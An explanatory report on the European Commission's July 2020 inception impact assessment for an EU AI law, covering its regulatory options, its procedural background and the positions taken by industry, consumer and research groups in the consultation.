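# The European Commission's July 2020 inception impact assessment for AI legislation

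## What was the inception impact assessment, and why did it appear in July 2020?

The inception impact assessment on artificial intelligence (AI) was a short planning document from the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). The Commission published it on 23 July 2020 and took comments from the public until 10 September. In it, the Commission described the problems it saw with AI, listed several ways the EU might legislate and gave a first idea of their likely effects. On 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, along with a much longer final impact assessment.

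The Commission registered the July document as Ares(2020)3896535. The department in charge was the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), which handles digital policy. In its comments, the Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology-policy think tank, quoted the document's full title, in which the Commission called the planned AI law a "legal act". That term covers both a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and a directive, which each member state must first turn into national law.

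Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020), a news report from that week, described options ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI applications. The Commission renumbered its options before April 2021, so "July options" here refers to those in the inception impact assessment and "April options" to those in the final impact assessment.

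### How the Commission prepared a law in 2020

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the ministers of the member states sit, then amend and adopt it. Before the Commission proposed anything with significant economic, environmental or social effects, its officials had to carry out an impact assessment. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2017) set the order of work:

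1. The department in charge entered its plan in an internal planning database, for a major initiative at least twelve months before the intended adoption. The responsible commissioner and vice-presidents then decided whether work could start.
2. The department wrote an inception impact assessment and agreed the text with the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating office, which put it online for comment.
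3. A group of officials from all the departments with an interest in the subject steered the consultation, which had to include twelve weeks of public consultation on the internet. They also collected evidence, some of it from outside contractors. For AI, DG CNECT commissioned Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, to supply part of the analysis.
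4. The officials drafted the impact assessment itself. They had to compare the options with one another and with a baseline, meaning what they expected to happen without new EU legislation.
5. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission that reviews draft impact assessments, gave its opinion. Without a positive one the plan went no further, and the Board would generally give only two. In the AI case the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) received a revised draft on 23 February 2021.
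6. The other departments examined the impact assessment and the draft law together.
7. The commissioners adopted the proposal as a body. The Commission then published the impact assessment and sent both texts to the Parliament and the Council.

An inception impact assessment therefore came near the start, before the Commission had gathered most of the evidence. The guidelines required it to describe the problem, the objectives, the options and the likely impacts of each, and to explain why the EU should act when member states could act alone (the question of subsidiarity). It also had to outline the work to come, so that outsiders knew when they could comment. The Commission wanted facts from them as well as opinions, and anyone with data on the problem could send it in while officials were still deciding what to study.

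DG CNECT had published another inception impact assessment three weeks earlier, on 2 July 2020, that illustrates the format. The European Commission's *Legislative framework for the governance of common European data spaces* (2020) opens with a box giving the title, department, likely type of measure and planned date. Four parts follow, covering context and problem, objectives and options, expected impacts, and evidence and consultation. The part on impacts covers the economy, society, the environment, fundamental rights and paperwork, and much of it is provisional. For instance, the Commission admitted that it had no detailed figures on the effects of a certification scheme for data services, and left them to a study still under way.

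None of this bound the Commission. Under the guidelines, political approval allowed preparatory work to begin but did not prejudge the impact assessment or the commissioners' later decision. Officials later printed a warning to the same effect on the form. The European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), an inception impact assessment on who pays when AI and other products cause damage, includes a notice that the Commission might drop the initiative and that everything in the document, including the timing, could change.

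The timetable for the AI legislation changed. In August 2020, the law firm Orrick told clients in its *AI Update* (2020) to expect the full impact assessment in December. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, expected the proposal in the first quarter of 2021. The assessment and the proposal both came out on 21 April 2021.

### From ethics guidelines to a White Paper

By July 2020 the Commission had spent two years narrowing the options, and in February it had published a plan that it clearly favoured, though every option formally remained open.

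The work began in 2018, when the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence with 52 members. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after reviewing more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

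The group turned them into a questionnaire to make them usable, and more than 350 organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, appeared on 17 July 2020, six days before the inception impact assessment. The law firm Orrick reproduced some of its questions, such as whether a system could leave people unsure if they are dealing with a human or a machine, and whether users have a way to report bias. Companies assess their own answers and may give some parts of the list more weight than others. Another law firm, Stephens Scown, pointed out in *EU White Paper on AI* that such a tool is only effective to the extent that companies use it.

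The trial run also gave the European Commission a reason to go beyond guidance. In its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultation paper of 19 February, the Commission concluded from the testers' feedback that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The Commission was also under political pressure. Ursula von der Leyen, its President from December 2019, had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. In that time she delivered the White Paper, which was a consultation rather than a bill.

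An early draft had leaked in mid-January. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, analysed it for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. The draft contained three main options:

- **A voluntary label.** Developers who met certain conditions could market their product as "ethical/trustworthy AI". Once they used the label, the authorities would hold them to the conditions.
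- **Rules for public authorities only.** These bodies would have to assess the effects of their algorithms, test data for bias, offer people redress and report on how well the systems worked. Under the same heading the Commission discussed a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public spaces, for companies as well as the state, with exceptions for purposes such as research and security.
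- **Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI.** These would apply to public and private users alike and leave everything else to existing law.

Two further measures could go with any of the three: amending the laws on product safety and liability, and having each member state name an authority to enforce the new rules.

Gasparotti and Harta thought that the Commission already leaned towards the high-risk option, and noted that the Commission advised against the facial recognition ban it had itself raised. They liked the label because it burdened only companies that chose to use it, but pointed out that companies rarely use the certification scheme in EU data protection law, because national authorities set different standards for the certificate. They worried that if the definition of "high risk" in the high-risk option stayed vague, companies would have a strong incentive to play down the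 risks of their products to escape the rules.

The draft had a partial answer to this in the form of a two-part test, and the Commission kept the idea in the published White Paper. An application would count as high-risk only if it met both conditions:

- it belongs to a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as healthcare or transport, and the law would list these sectors;
- the particular use is itself likely to create significant risks, for example of injury or death, or of legal consequences for a person.

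A hospital's appointment system would not count as high-risk, because although healthcare is a listed sector, a fault in the booking software does not normally hurt anyone seriously. The list of sectors gives companies some certainty, since a firm outside those sectors knows that the rules do not apply to it, but it misses dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. The Commission therefore added exceptions: it would treat AI for recruitment, and remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance from bodily features, for example by facial recognition), as high-risk in any sector. It had dropped the temporary ban on facial recognition from the text and called instead for a public debate on the subject.

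The leaked draft had contained almost no detail on the requirements beyond a mention of transparency and accountability. By February the Commission had five kinds of requirement, which Scalzo (2021), a DG CNECT official, later listed on a slide for the medical technology industry: training data, the keeping of data and records, information to be provided, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Most of these recognisably come from the expert group. One of the group's seven requirements, societal and environmental well-being, has no counterpart among the five, perhaps because it is hard to test in a product.

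Providers of high-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, before they could sell it. A voluntary labelling scheme would cover all other AI. The Commission had thus combined two of the three leaked options, which the draft had presented as alternatives, and dropped the rules that would have applied only to public authorities. The July 2020 document covered only the AI law. Changes to the safety and liability laws went ahead separately, and the European Commission's final *Impact Assessment* (2021) lists them as two further initiatives alongside the AI law.

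### Why the Commission asked twice

The consultation on the White Paper ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The Commission reported more than 1,250 respondents in its final impact assessment. According to Stephens Scown, 31% of respondents were EU citizens and 29% were companies and business associations.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI Act proposal reports that a large majority of respondents saw gaps in existing law or a need for new legislation, while several warned against duplicate obligations and overregulation. This is weaker support for a new AI law than it first appears, because the summary groups respondents who wanted one with those who saw a gap in, for example, the product safety rules and might have been content to amend them. Respondents also chose to take part, as in any open consultation, so the result does not measure public opinion. Still,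 the Commission's final impact assessment cited the consultation as support for legislating, alongside a mandate from the heads of government and a request from the European Parliament.

The Commission asked for comments again less than six weeks after the White Paper consultation closed, probably mainly because its procedures required it. Under the 2017 guidelines, every initiative with an impact assessment needed an inception impact assessment that was open for feedback, and a White Paper did not count as one. In the White Paper, the Commission had asked people about a plan it had largely settled on. For an impact assessment, it had to start from the widest range of alternatives, including no new law and measures short of regulation, and the guidelines warned officials against "straw man" options that serve only to make the preferred one look good. The Commission published these alternatives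 for public comment in July.

As a result, the long consultation, which would normally have followed the inception impact assessment, came before it, and most people who commented on AI regulation in 2020 did so without seeing the list of alternatives. Seven weeks in the summer could seem enough for the second round because the Commission had already held a full public consultation. After publishing the July document, which drew more than 130 comments, the Commission held workshops and other events.

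Some respondents answered both times. SHERPA (2020), a research project on the ethics of AI, had commented on the White Paper in June, and on 10 September it repeated its call for mandatory EU rules.

In *Better regulation*, a policy paper dated 29 April 2021, eight days after the AI Act proposal, the Commission conceded that repeated consultations like these on one initiative could strain the people who answer them. It announced that it would merge the feedback on inception impact assessments with the public consultation in a single "call for evidence". People would normally have twelve weeks to reply. Over the summer holidays they would usually have fourteen, twice as long as in July 2020.

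The Commission continued to use the old form for a while after the announcement. Its inception impact assessment on liability dates from 30 June 2021, two months later, and the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) replaced the 2017 edition on 3 November. Calls for evidence were still in use in January 2026, when the Commission opened one on better regulation itself to improve the consultation system, among other things, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026).

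## What did the document propose?

Several organisations quoted the inception impact assessment in their comments on it. The fullest extracts are in *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, which replied to the document passage by passage.

### Gaps in safety law and hidden discrimination

The Commission saw two gaps in EU product safety law. The law did not explicitly cover stand-alone software, such as a program that a factory buys for machines it already owns. It also dealt with the risks present when a product goes on sale, and assumed the product would stay "static". An AI system can change after sale as it learns from new data, so it may behave differently than it did when it passed its checks. Even a system that never changes works with probabilities, and will get some cases wrong when nothing is broken.

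As a result, companies could not be sure which rules applied to the AI products they sold or used. The authorities that check products on the market might also be unsure whether they could intervene, and might lack the legal powers or technical means to inspect an AI system.

The Commission was already revising two laws that dealt with some of these safety problems, the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive, and promised to keep the new initiative consistent with them. The safety gaps were a fairly weak argument for a separate AI law, since amending existing laws could close at least some of them. The argument from fundamental rights was harder to answer by amending product laws, because software can discriminate in any sector, with or without a physical product.

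EU law already prohibited many kinds of discrimination, but victims have to notice it before they can complain. *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), from a privacy group in Washington, quotes the Commission's warning that biased outcomes "might remain completely unperceived or difficult to challenge" without documentation of how a system works and what goals it pursues. A rejected job applicant, for instance, usually cannot tell that software ranked her application, let alone that it ranks women below equally qualified men, and the employer may not know about the bias either.

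The law firm Orrick's summary also listed the concern that facial recognition and other surveillance could threaten privacy and free expression. It also noted that people harmed by AI could find it hard to trace the damage back to something a person did or failed to do, which they may have to prove to get compensation. The Commission also had to consider that, if it did nothing, member states might each regulate AI in their own way, leaving companies with different rules in different countries.

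### The four aims

The Commission lettered its aims (a) to (d):

- (a) to enforce existing EU law on safety, fundamental rights and discrimination effectively, by making sure that authorities and private claimants have the documentation they need;
- (b) to give legal certainty to businesses that sell or use AI in the EU;
- (c) to prevent significant risks to fundamental rights and safety where possible, and otherwise to minimise them;
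- (d) to create one harmonised framework, so that businesses do not have to pay for complying with different national rules.

Aim (a) is modest because better records help people use their existing rights but create no new ones. Aim (d) had more influence on the choice between the options, because Commission guidance cannot stop a member state from passing its own binding AI law. Anyone who took this aim seriously therefore had a reason to prefer EU legislation before comparing the options in detail.

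### The options, from the baseline to binding rules

Under Option 0, the baseline, EU policy would not change. Many existing laws would still apply to AI. In ISFE's *Comments to the European Commission Inception impact Assessment* (2020), the European video games industry pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions and gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similar effects on them.

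**July Option 1** was soft law. The EU would pass no legislation and would encourage industry to act by itself. The response from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, *A European Legal Act laying down Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives companies' own ethical codes as an example. Companies would also report on or assess their own compliance. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Commission Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) says the Commission did not explain how.

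**July Option 2** was an EU law that would set up a voluntary labelling scheme, like the one in the leaked draft. The scheme would bind only the companies that joined. The Commission wanted the label to show the market that an AI application was trustworthy.

It is less clear which products could carry the label. ISFE and the European Banking Federation described a label for AI that is not high-risk, as in the White Paper, but EPIC mentioned no such limit in its summary of the option. If the scheme excluded high-risk systems, July Option 2 on its own would not have addressed the systems that worried the Commission most.

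**July Option 3** was an EU law with mandatory requirements, including requirements on transparency, oversight and accuracy. The Commission offered three versions:

- July Option 3a would cover only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. The law could combine the general requirements with rules on the circumstances in which these systems may operate and with common safeguards. Data protection law would continue to apply.
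- July Option 3b would cover only high-risk AI. The law could identify it by the White Paper's two criteria, sector and use, or in some other way.
- July Option 3c would cover all AI applications.

**July Option 4** was a combination of any of the other options, depending on the level of risk. The White Paper plan was one such combination, of July Option 2 and July Option 3b.

The July list has no "sectoral" option. The *Consultation Response* (2020) from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other firms in the wholesale markets, goes through the July options one by one under their titles, and none is sectoral. EPIC's summary has no sectoral option either. The sectoral, "ad hoc" approach is Option 2 in the European Commission's final impact assessment of April 2021. The two lists are easy to confuse because Option 2 in the July list was the label,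 and because July's Option 3b could take a system's sector into account.

### Three systems under the July options

The table shows the differences by giving the new binding duties for three examples, using the White Paper's test for high risk. In the first, cameras in a railway station compare every passer-by's face with a list of wanted people. In the second, an employer uses software that reads CVs and picks the applicants to interview. In the third, a factory uses a program that schedules its machines to use less electricity.

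| July option | Station facial recognition | CV-screening tool | Factory energy optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: baseline | None | None | None |
| 1: soft law | None | None | None |
| 2: voluntary label | Only with the label | Only with the label | Only with the label |
| 3a: remote biometric identification | Yes | None | None |
| 3b: high-risk AI | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3c: all AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
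| 4: if it combines 2 and 3b | Yes | Yes | Only with the label |

Other combinations under July Option 4 would have had different results. For example, if the Commission had combined soft law with July Option 3a, new duties would have applied only to the station's cameras.

Other laws may still apply where "None" appears. The GDPR covers the cameras and the CV tool under every option, because both handle personal data. It has little bearing on the optimiser, which mostly handles data about machines.

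The effect of a voluntary label depends largely on what customers ask for, and the customers here are the station operator, the employer and the factory owner. The factory owner bears the consequences of an optimiser's mistakes, so he has good reason to want a trustworthy one. The station operator and the employer have less at stake, because most of the mistakes affect passengers and job applicants, who do not choose the product. EPIC made a similar point about predictive policing and emotion detection, which organisations use on people who never agreed to it. A label would therefore probably have worked best for the optimiser, which is the least dangerous of the three products.

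July Option 3a would cover the station's cameras because they pick people out of a crowd. It might not cover a ticket gate that compares a passenger's face with the photo on their pass, since the gate only confirms that the passenger is who they claim to be. Keidanren asked the Commission to clarify the difference between identifying people remotely and authenticating them in this way.

The results for July Option 3b depend heavily on the test for high risk. The White Paper's exceptions for remote biometric identification and recruitment settle the first two cases, but the optimiser would have to meet both of the paper's conditions. EPICENTER's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a think-tank briefing, includes energy among the White Paper's examples of high-risk sectors, but a factory that saves electricity is not an energy company. A fault in the optimiser would normally only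 waste power, and Keidanren gave the optimisation of energy use as an example of AI that poses no risk to safety or fundamental rights.

If the same program also controlled the ventilation that clears fumes from the factory floor, a fault could injure workers. The program would still not count as high-risk under the White Paper's test unless the law listed manufacturing as a high-risk sector. A test based only on use would classify it as high-risk. The Commission left room for such a test when it wrote that high-risk applications "could be otherwise defined".

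Under July Option 3c, the optimiser would face binding duties, which could be heavy or light. Keidanren and vzbv disagreed about the option partly because they interpreted it differently. Keidanren expected it to set uniform criteria for all applications, which would raise the cost of harmless ones for no benefit. vzbv supported it on the understanding that requirements would rise with the risk and that most systems would have only light duties, such as transparency.

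### What the Commission left open

The Commission had not decided what counts as AI. It asked whether the definition should be narrow or broad, and its examples included machine learning, expert systems and automated decision-making. The choice could change the results in the table. Suppose the CV tool contains no machine learning and rejects everyone without a university degree because a programmer wrote that rule. Only a broad definition would cover the tool, although a rejected applicant is no better off either way. The European Banking Federation wanted a narrow definition, but also thought it unfair to treat a well-tested machine-learning system as high-risk but not a bad set of handwritten rules.

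It was also unclear who would decide which uses are high-risk. AFME asked the Commission for the criteria, the procedure and the body responsible. AFME assumed that either the Commission or the authorities for each sector would decide, and noted that a sector's authority can only supervise the firms and activities within its remit.

The document also left open how duties would be divided between the companies involved. A software firm may develop the CV tool and sell it to hundreds of employers. The firm knows how the tool works, while each employer knows how it uses the results. In the White Paper, the Commission had proposed giving each duty to whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. The European Banking Federation complained that the July options did not consider the supply chain, and pointed out that banks do not have full knowledge of the AI they buy.

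On enforcement, the European Banking Federation commented on a proposed framework for cooperation between national authorities. Cooperation alone does not let an authority demand a company's data or take a product off the market. vzbv asked for money, skilled staff and legal powers to audit AI systems at any time, which suggests that the Commission had not yet settled such details.

None of the July options was a ban. Option 3a came closest, because it would have allowed remote biometric identification only in certain circumstances. The Commission had not said what those circumstances might be, so the result could have been anything from a few formalities to a near-total prohibition. vzbv wanted the authorities to be able to ban AI systems that pose intolerable risks. It also wanted remote biometric identification kept out of public places until researchers had properly studied its effects.

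### Costs, trust and small firms

The Commission's initial assessment of the effects was mostly qualitative. It expected new rules to raise the cost of developing some AI systems, and accepted that companies might never build some desirable systems if compliance costs outweighed the benefits. It thought a voluntary label would probably cost little.

The document also proposed that the full assessment estimate how much cost the law itself would add, beyond what a responsible company would spend anyway. If the maker of the CV tool already spends €50,000 a year on testing it for bias, and the law requires tests that cost €60,000, the law adds only €10,000. A competitor that does no testing would have to pay the full €60,000. An estimate that ignored existing good practice would overstate the cost of regulation.

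On the other side, the Commission argued that the size of the economic benefits depends on how much trust increases, and that people will trust AI more if they can rely on legal requirements, and go to court over them if necessary, than if they depend on voluntary commitments. This argument favoured July Option 3 over July Option 1, although the list of options was formally neutral.

Some evidence available in September 2020 supported the Commission's argument. vzbv cited a survey in eight member states by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, in which 50% of respondents in Sweden and 55% in Portugal thought the existing rules were not adequate for AI. However, about 56% of consumers in the same survey had little trust in the authorities to control AI effectively. Passing a law may do little for people's trust if they do not expect anyone to enforce it. The benefits the Commission hoped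 for therefore depended on enforcement, which it had left largely undecided.

Legislators often exempt small firms from some obligations because these firms have less revenue to cover the fixed costs of compliance. But the Commission observed that small and medium-sized enterprises can affect millions of people, since software is so easy to distribute. An exemption based on size could cover a tiny company whose CV tool thousands of employers use. According to Orrick, the full study was to compare the effects on small and large companies.

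The target date for that work was December 2020, less than four months after the deadline for comments. Keidanren asked for ample time because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and for more discussion with industry.

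## Who answered, and what did they want?

The European Commission counted more than 130 comments on the inception impact assessment, about a tenth as many as on the White Paper. The main text of its final impact assessment gives only this total, without breaking it down by country, kind of respondent or preferred option, and refers readers to an annex for details of the consultations. The replies that organisations published themselves show the main arguments, but they are not a representative sample, because trade associations and campaign groups routinely publish their position papers and individual citizens rarely do.

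Several of the published replies came from industries with their own detailed rules, including one from MedTech Europe (2020), which represents makers of medical devices and diagnostic tests. ANEC (2020), one of the groups that wanted more regulation, represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards and was a member of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, summarises its reply in *Next phase of the European AI regulation process*.

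| Respondent | Preferred approach | View of the voluntary label (July Option 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Keidanren | July Option 1 (soft law) where existing rules fall short | No comment |
| European Banking Federation | July Option 1, or 3b (high-risk AI) if there had to be a law | Against |
| AFME | July Option 1, though 3a (remote biometric identification) or 3b could be suitable | Against |
| ISFE | July Option 1 for low-risk AI, perhaps new rules for uses such as facial recognition | Against |
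| MedTech Europe | July Options 0 (no change) and 1 for medical AI | Wary |
| SHERPA | A mandatory EU framework | For, if robust |
| ALLAI | July Options 2, 3a and 3b together | For |
| ANEC | July Option 3c (all AI), with stricter rules for high-risk AI | Only after clear laws and enforcement |
| EPIC | July Option 3c | Better than soft law, but inadequate |

### Whether to legislate at all

Keidanren thought that it was too early to define high-risk AI and that rules without a firm basis could hold back useful products. It suggested that companies take voluntary steps, which government and industry would evaluate together. It also said that businesses could settle many of their rights and duties towards each other by contract. It warned that if the EU imposed heavy conditions instead, companies might launch products late in Europe or not at all.

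However, Keidanren reported that uncertainty about what the rules allow and how to prove compliance had undermined many business negotiations. Soft law may not remove that uncertainty, since a court does not have to follow a code of conduct. This may be why Keidanren welcomed the Commission's aim of a harmonised framework even though it preferred to avoid new legislation.

The two financial associations wanted the authorities to explain how existing law applies to AI. AFME argued that a law about one technology soon becomes outdated, and that people need to be able to trust the firm rather than the tool. An unfair loan refusal does the same harm whether the bank used machine learning or a spreadsheet.

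EPIC replied that companies everywhere were already free to regulate themselves, and that the harms had grown anyway. Most of its evidence concerned facial recognition in the United States:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a non-white person than for a white person.
- Researchers at MIT and Stanford tested three commercial programs and found an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. (The programs had to judge a person's gender from a photo, which is a different task from identifying someone.)
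- Amazon's Rekognition system wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photos of people who had been arrested.

These results are good evidence that companies sold flawed systems when no law specifically required them to test for bias. They are weaker evidence of how the same companies would behave in the EU, where data protection and equality law already applied.

SHERPA wanted mandatory rules that EU authorities could enforce both before and after a system goes on sale, and effective ways for people to complain and get redress. It considered human rights and safety priorities in themselves, and disagreed that protecting rights is mainly a way to make people trust AI.

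Supporters of legislation differed on how much freedom member states should have to set their own rules. EPIC wanted EU rules to be a minimum that each country could exceed, which conflicted with the Commission's aim of a single framework. If France could add its own tests for recruitment software, its residents might be better protected, but a firm selling it in all 27 countries could again face 27 sets of rules.

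### All AI or only high-risk AI

EPIC's main argument for covering all AI was that organisations reuse data, so information collected for a harmless purpose can end up in a dangerous system. EPIC cited a British contract that let the consultancy McKinsey keep and repurpose sensitive personal data for seven years after its COVID-19 work ended. It also cited the US Secret Service's purchase of location data that brokers had gathered from ordinary phone apps.

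A law on high-risk AI would still apply once somebody used the data in a high-risk system, but by then it may be too late to find out how the data were collected or to ask people for permission. The GDPR addresses part of this problem by restricting the use of personal data for new purposes. It still applied in the United Kingdom when the McKinsey contract was signed, so EPIC had some reason to doubt that the GDPR was enough.

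ANEC made the more practical argument that somebody has to assess a system before anyone can know how risky it is. It wanted every AI system to undergo an appropriate risk assessment and then face requirements in proportion to the result. It also wanted consumers to have certain rights whatever the level of risk, including rights to an explanation, to object and to go to court.

ISFE, which represents the video game industry in Europe, said that compulsory requirements for low-risk applications would divert a disproportionate share of companies' resources. AI in video games mostly operates in a controlled virtual world, and ISFE thought guidelines were enough for matters such as transparency and the human moderation of online communities. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, wanted the EU to regulate only high-risk AI and let industry work out the detailed requirements through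 soft law.

ALLAI and ANEC favoured different options, but their positions were fairly close. ALLAI proposed firm limits on a few exceptionally powerful uses, mandatory requirements for AI with medium to high impact, and soft law for the rest. ANEC's version of July Option 3c would also put most of the burden on the riskiest systems. They differed mainly on low-risk products such as games. ANEC would require the maker to assess the product and respect the new consumer rights, while ALLAI would let the maker decide whether to do more than existing law requires.

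### How to recognise high-risk AI

AFME saw a loophole in the White Paper's list of high-risk sectors. If the list included banking but not retail, a bank that used software to decide who may pay in instalments would have to follow the new rules, but an online shop using the same software would not. A customer whom the software wrongly rejected would be in the same position either way. AFME therefore asked for "same activity, same risks, same rules".

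AFME also insisted that finance is not a high-risk sector. Its loophole argument does not support that conclusion, because rules based on the activity would also cover a bank's credit software if the activity is risky enough. Similarly, ALLAI wanted the law's scope to depend mainly on the effect on people and society, since companies could exploit gaps in a definition that lists techniques.

Respondents disagreed more about which effects count. The European Banking Federation wanted to include only applications that could cause serious harm, and gave danger to life as its example. EPIC was also worried about less visible harm. In 2017 the rental company Airbnb bought Trooly, whose software searches databases and social networks to score how trustworthy a person is. According to EPIC, the company claimed that it could detect traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. A bad score is unlikely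 to endanger anyone's life, but people might lose a place to stay because of a judgement they never see.

If the Commission insisted on a high-risk category, EPIC wanted a very broad one, covering every program that affects groups of people unequally, invades privacy or lacks adequate data security. Unequal effects and security flaws often become apparent only after testing or use, so a company might not know in advance which rules applied to its product.

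MedTech Europe wanted the definition to be as narrow as possible and to follow a product's intended use. ANEC thought intended use was too narrow a basis because it leaves out what a learning system may come to do, and asked the Commission to consider foreseeable use as well. The difference matters when customers find new uses for a product. For example, a company may sell emotion-detection software for testing advertisements while knowing that some employers will try it on job applicants. The seller can avoid the rules by describing the product carefully if only intended use counts, but has to guess how far its responsibility extends if any foreseeable use counts.

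ANEC also wanted the assessment to consider mental health, the environment and the loss of an internet connection, and assessors to have access to a system's algorithms, code and data. Keidanren, by contrast, thought the White Paper's criteria were still very difficult to validate technically. It asked for a gradual approach based on a road map that experts would help to write. It pointed out that physical safeguards can remove a risk that the software alone would create. For example, a factory robot with unreliable software is much less dangerous inside a locked cage.

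### Facial recognition and other biometrics

No respondent in the table asked for a law on remote biometric identification alone. ALLAI wanted July Option 3a as part of a larger package, and ANEC called for legislation on who may use biometric technology and how, before its use in public spaces became widespread. EPIC thought July Options 3b and 3c would protect people better than 3a. This fits its other examples, since a law limited to biometric identification would not cover software that scores tenants or job applicants.

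Some industry groups were also open to specific rules. ISFE said new regulation might be necessary for facial recognition, and AFME thought a law for a limited category of AI could be tailored to the particular risks. AFME added that the Commission would need criteria for choosing the category and keeping it up to date.

Keidanren was more hesitant because it saw no agreement yet on what counts as biometric data. It asked for practical guidelines that would define remote biometric identification, classify its uses and set conditions for them, so that the law would not restrict private companies unnecessarily. ANEC's reason for acting early applies here too, because it is much harder to remove thousands of facial recognition cameras from a city than to set conditions before they are installed.

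### The voluntary label

The label had critics among both industry and consumer groups, although they had quite different reasons.

The European Banking Federation argued that if some products carry a "trustworthy" label, customers will assume that the others are not trustworthy. Companies would then have to join the nominally voluntary scheme. Customers could not tell whether an unlabelled product had failed the test or its maker had never applied. The federation also noted that a trustworthy AI component does not guarantee that the whole service is trustworthy, or that a particular result is right.

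AFME added that companies would have to pay for audits and that the results would be hard to compare, since firms may measure "accuracy", for example, in different ways. ISFE objected that if a company that joined had to meet every requirement for high-risk AI, the scheme would in effect treat its harmless product as high-risk. MedTech Europe objected that the scheme would cause confusion with the CE mark, which medical devices already have to carry to show that they meet EU requirements.

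EPIC, however, expected the label to achieve little. It feared that companies would use the label to charge more, which would disadvantage people on low incomes, and thought the money for running the scheme could do more good elsewhere. ANEC pointed out that the technology in goods with the EU's Ecolabel, which is for environmentally friendly products, generally stays the same after the check. But an AI system may keep learning, so its label could become out of date while still on the product.

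The label could hardly put pressure on companies to join and also be useless for the same product, because companies feel no pressure if customers ignore it. The banks may have been right about services that people choose for themselves, and EPIC about systems that others use on them.

The supporters attached conditions. SHERPA considered a label valuable alongside mandatory rules if it was clear, robust and more than symbolic. ALLAI wanted a label only for low-impact AI. ANEC was willing to consider one once the law and its enforcement were in place. None of the three saw a label as a substitute for legislation.

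### Banks, medical devices and research

Industries that already had strict rules mostly asked the Commission not to add a second set. MedTech Europe made the most detailed case. EU law already required medical software, with or without AI, to pass checks before sale, and required manufacturers to monitor it afterwards. MedTech Europe answered the Commission's point that safety law assumes "static" products by saying that device manufacturers must assess how any change could affect safety, including changes in software that keeps learning, and must agree procedures for this with the outside bodies that certify their products. It therefore wanted the AI law to exclude medical devices explicitly, and warned that overlapping rules could delay patients' access to new technology.

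This case had two weak points. The main EU regulation on medical devices did not take effect until May 2021, and the one on diagnostic tests followed a year later, so in September 2020 there was little experience of how well they worked for AI. MedTech Europe also thought that more guidance on continuous learning might help. ALLAI listed medical devices among the areas where it saw legal gaps that the Commission had not mentioned, and proposed a "stress test" of existing law to find out where AI causes problems. If that test had found no serious gaps, it could have supported MedTech Europe's position.

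The banks argued that financial regulation and the GDPR already protected their customers, whatever technology a bank used. AFME listed existing duties, including those on consumer protection, outsourcing and managing risks from mathematical models. These rules mainly bind regulated firms, and AFME accepted that firms outside financial regulation might bring new risks. It suggested reviewing which firms the regulators supervise. The banks' complaint that they lack full knowledge of the AI they buy also suggests that supervising banks alone may not be enough.

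BSA (2020), a trade association for software companies, wanted to divide responsibility between those who develop AI and those who use it. The GDPR makes a similar distinction between the "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data, and the "processor", who acts on the controller's behalf. The comparison is imperfect because a processor follows a customer's instructions, while an AI developer often makes the most important design decisions before it has any customers.

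Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, objected in *Research is Important for AI … and AI for Research* that the Commission had not mentioned research and that its document was "purely business oriented". It argued that scientists help to develop AI systems, so they too needed to know when they might be liable for damage. It also wanted the law to support the sharing of research data, and stressed that scientists need reliable data and tools.

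It did not ask for a complete exemption, and its own examples show why one would be difficult to justify. Research funders may use AI to find reviewers or make a first assessment of grant applications. If the AI wrongly rejects a scientist's application, the scientist has much the same problem as a wrongly rejected job applicant.

### What the governments and Parliament wanted

In its conclusions of 9 June 2020, the Council had already asked the Commission for concrete proposals that took existing law into account and followed a "risk-based, proportionate and, if necessary, regulatory approach", according to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. The words "if necessary" left room for governments that preferred soft law. Fourteen of the 27 member states later favoured a voluntary label in a joint paper. Such a label could be combined with binding rules for high-risk AI, as in the White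 Paper.

Other requests came after the comment period had closed. At a special meeting on 1 and 2 October, the European Council of heads of state or government asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. AFME had pointed out the lack of one three weeks earlier. The European Commission later noted in its final impact assessment that the Council presidency's conclusions of 21 October called for action on AI systems that are opaque, biased or partly unpredictable, to ensure that they respect fundamental rights and that authorities can enforce the law.

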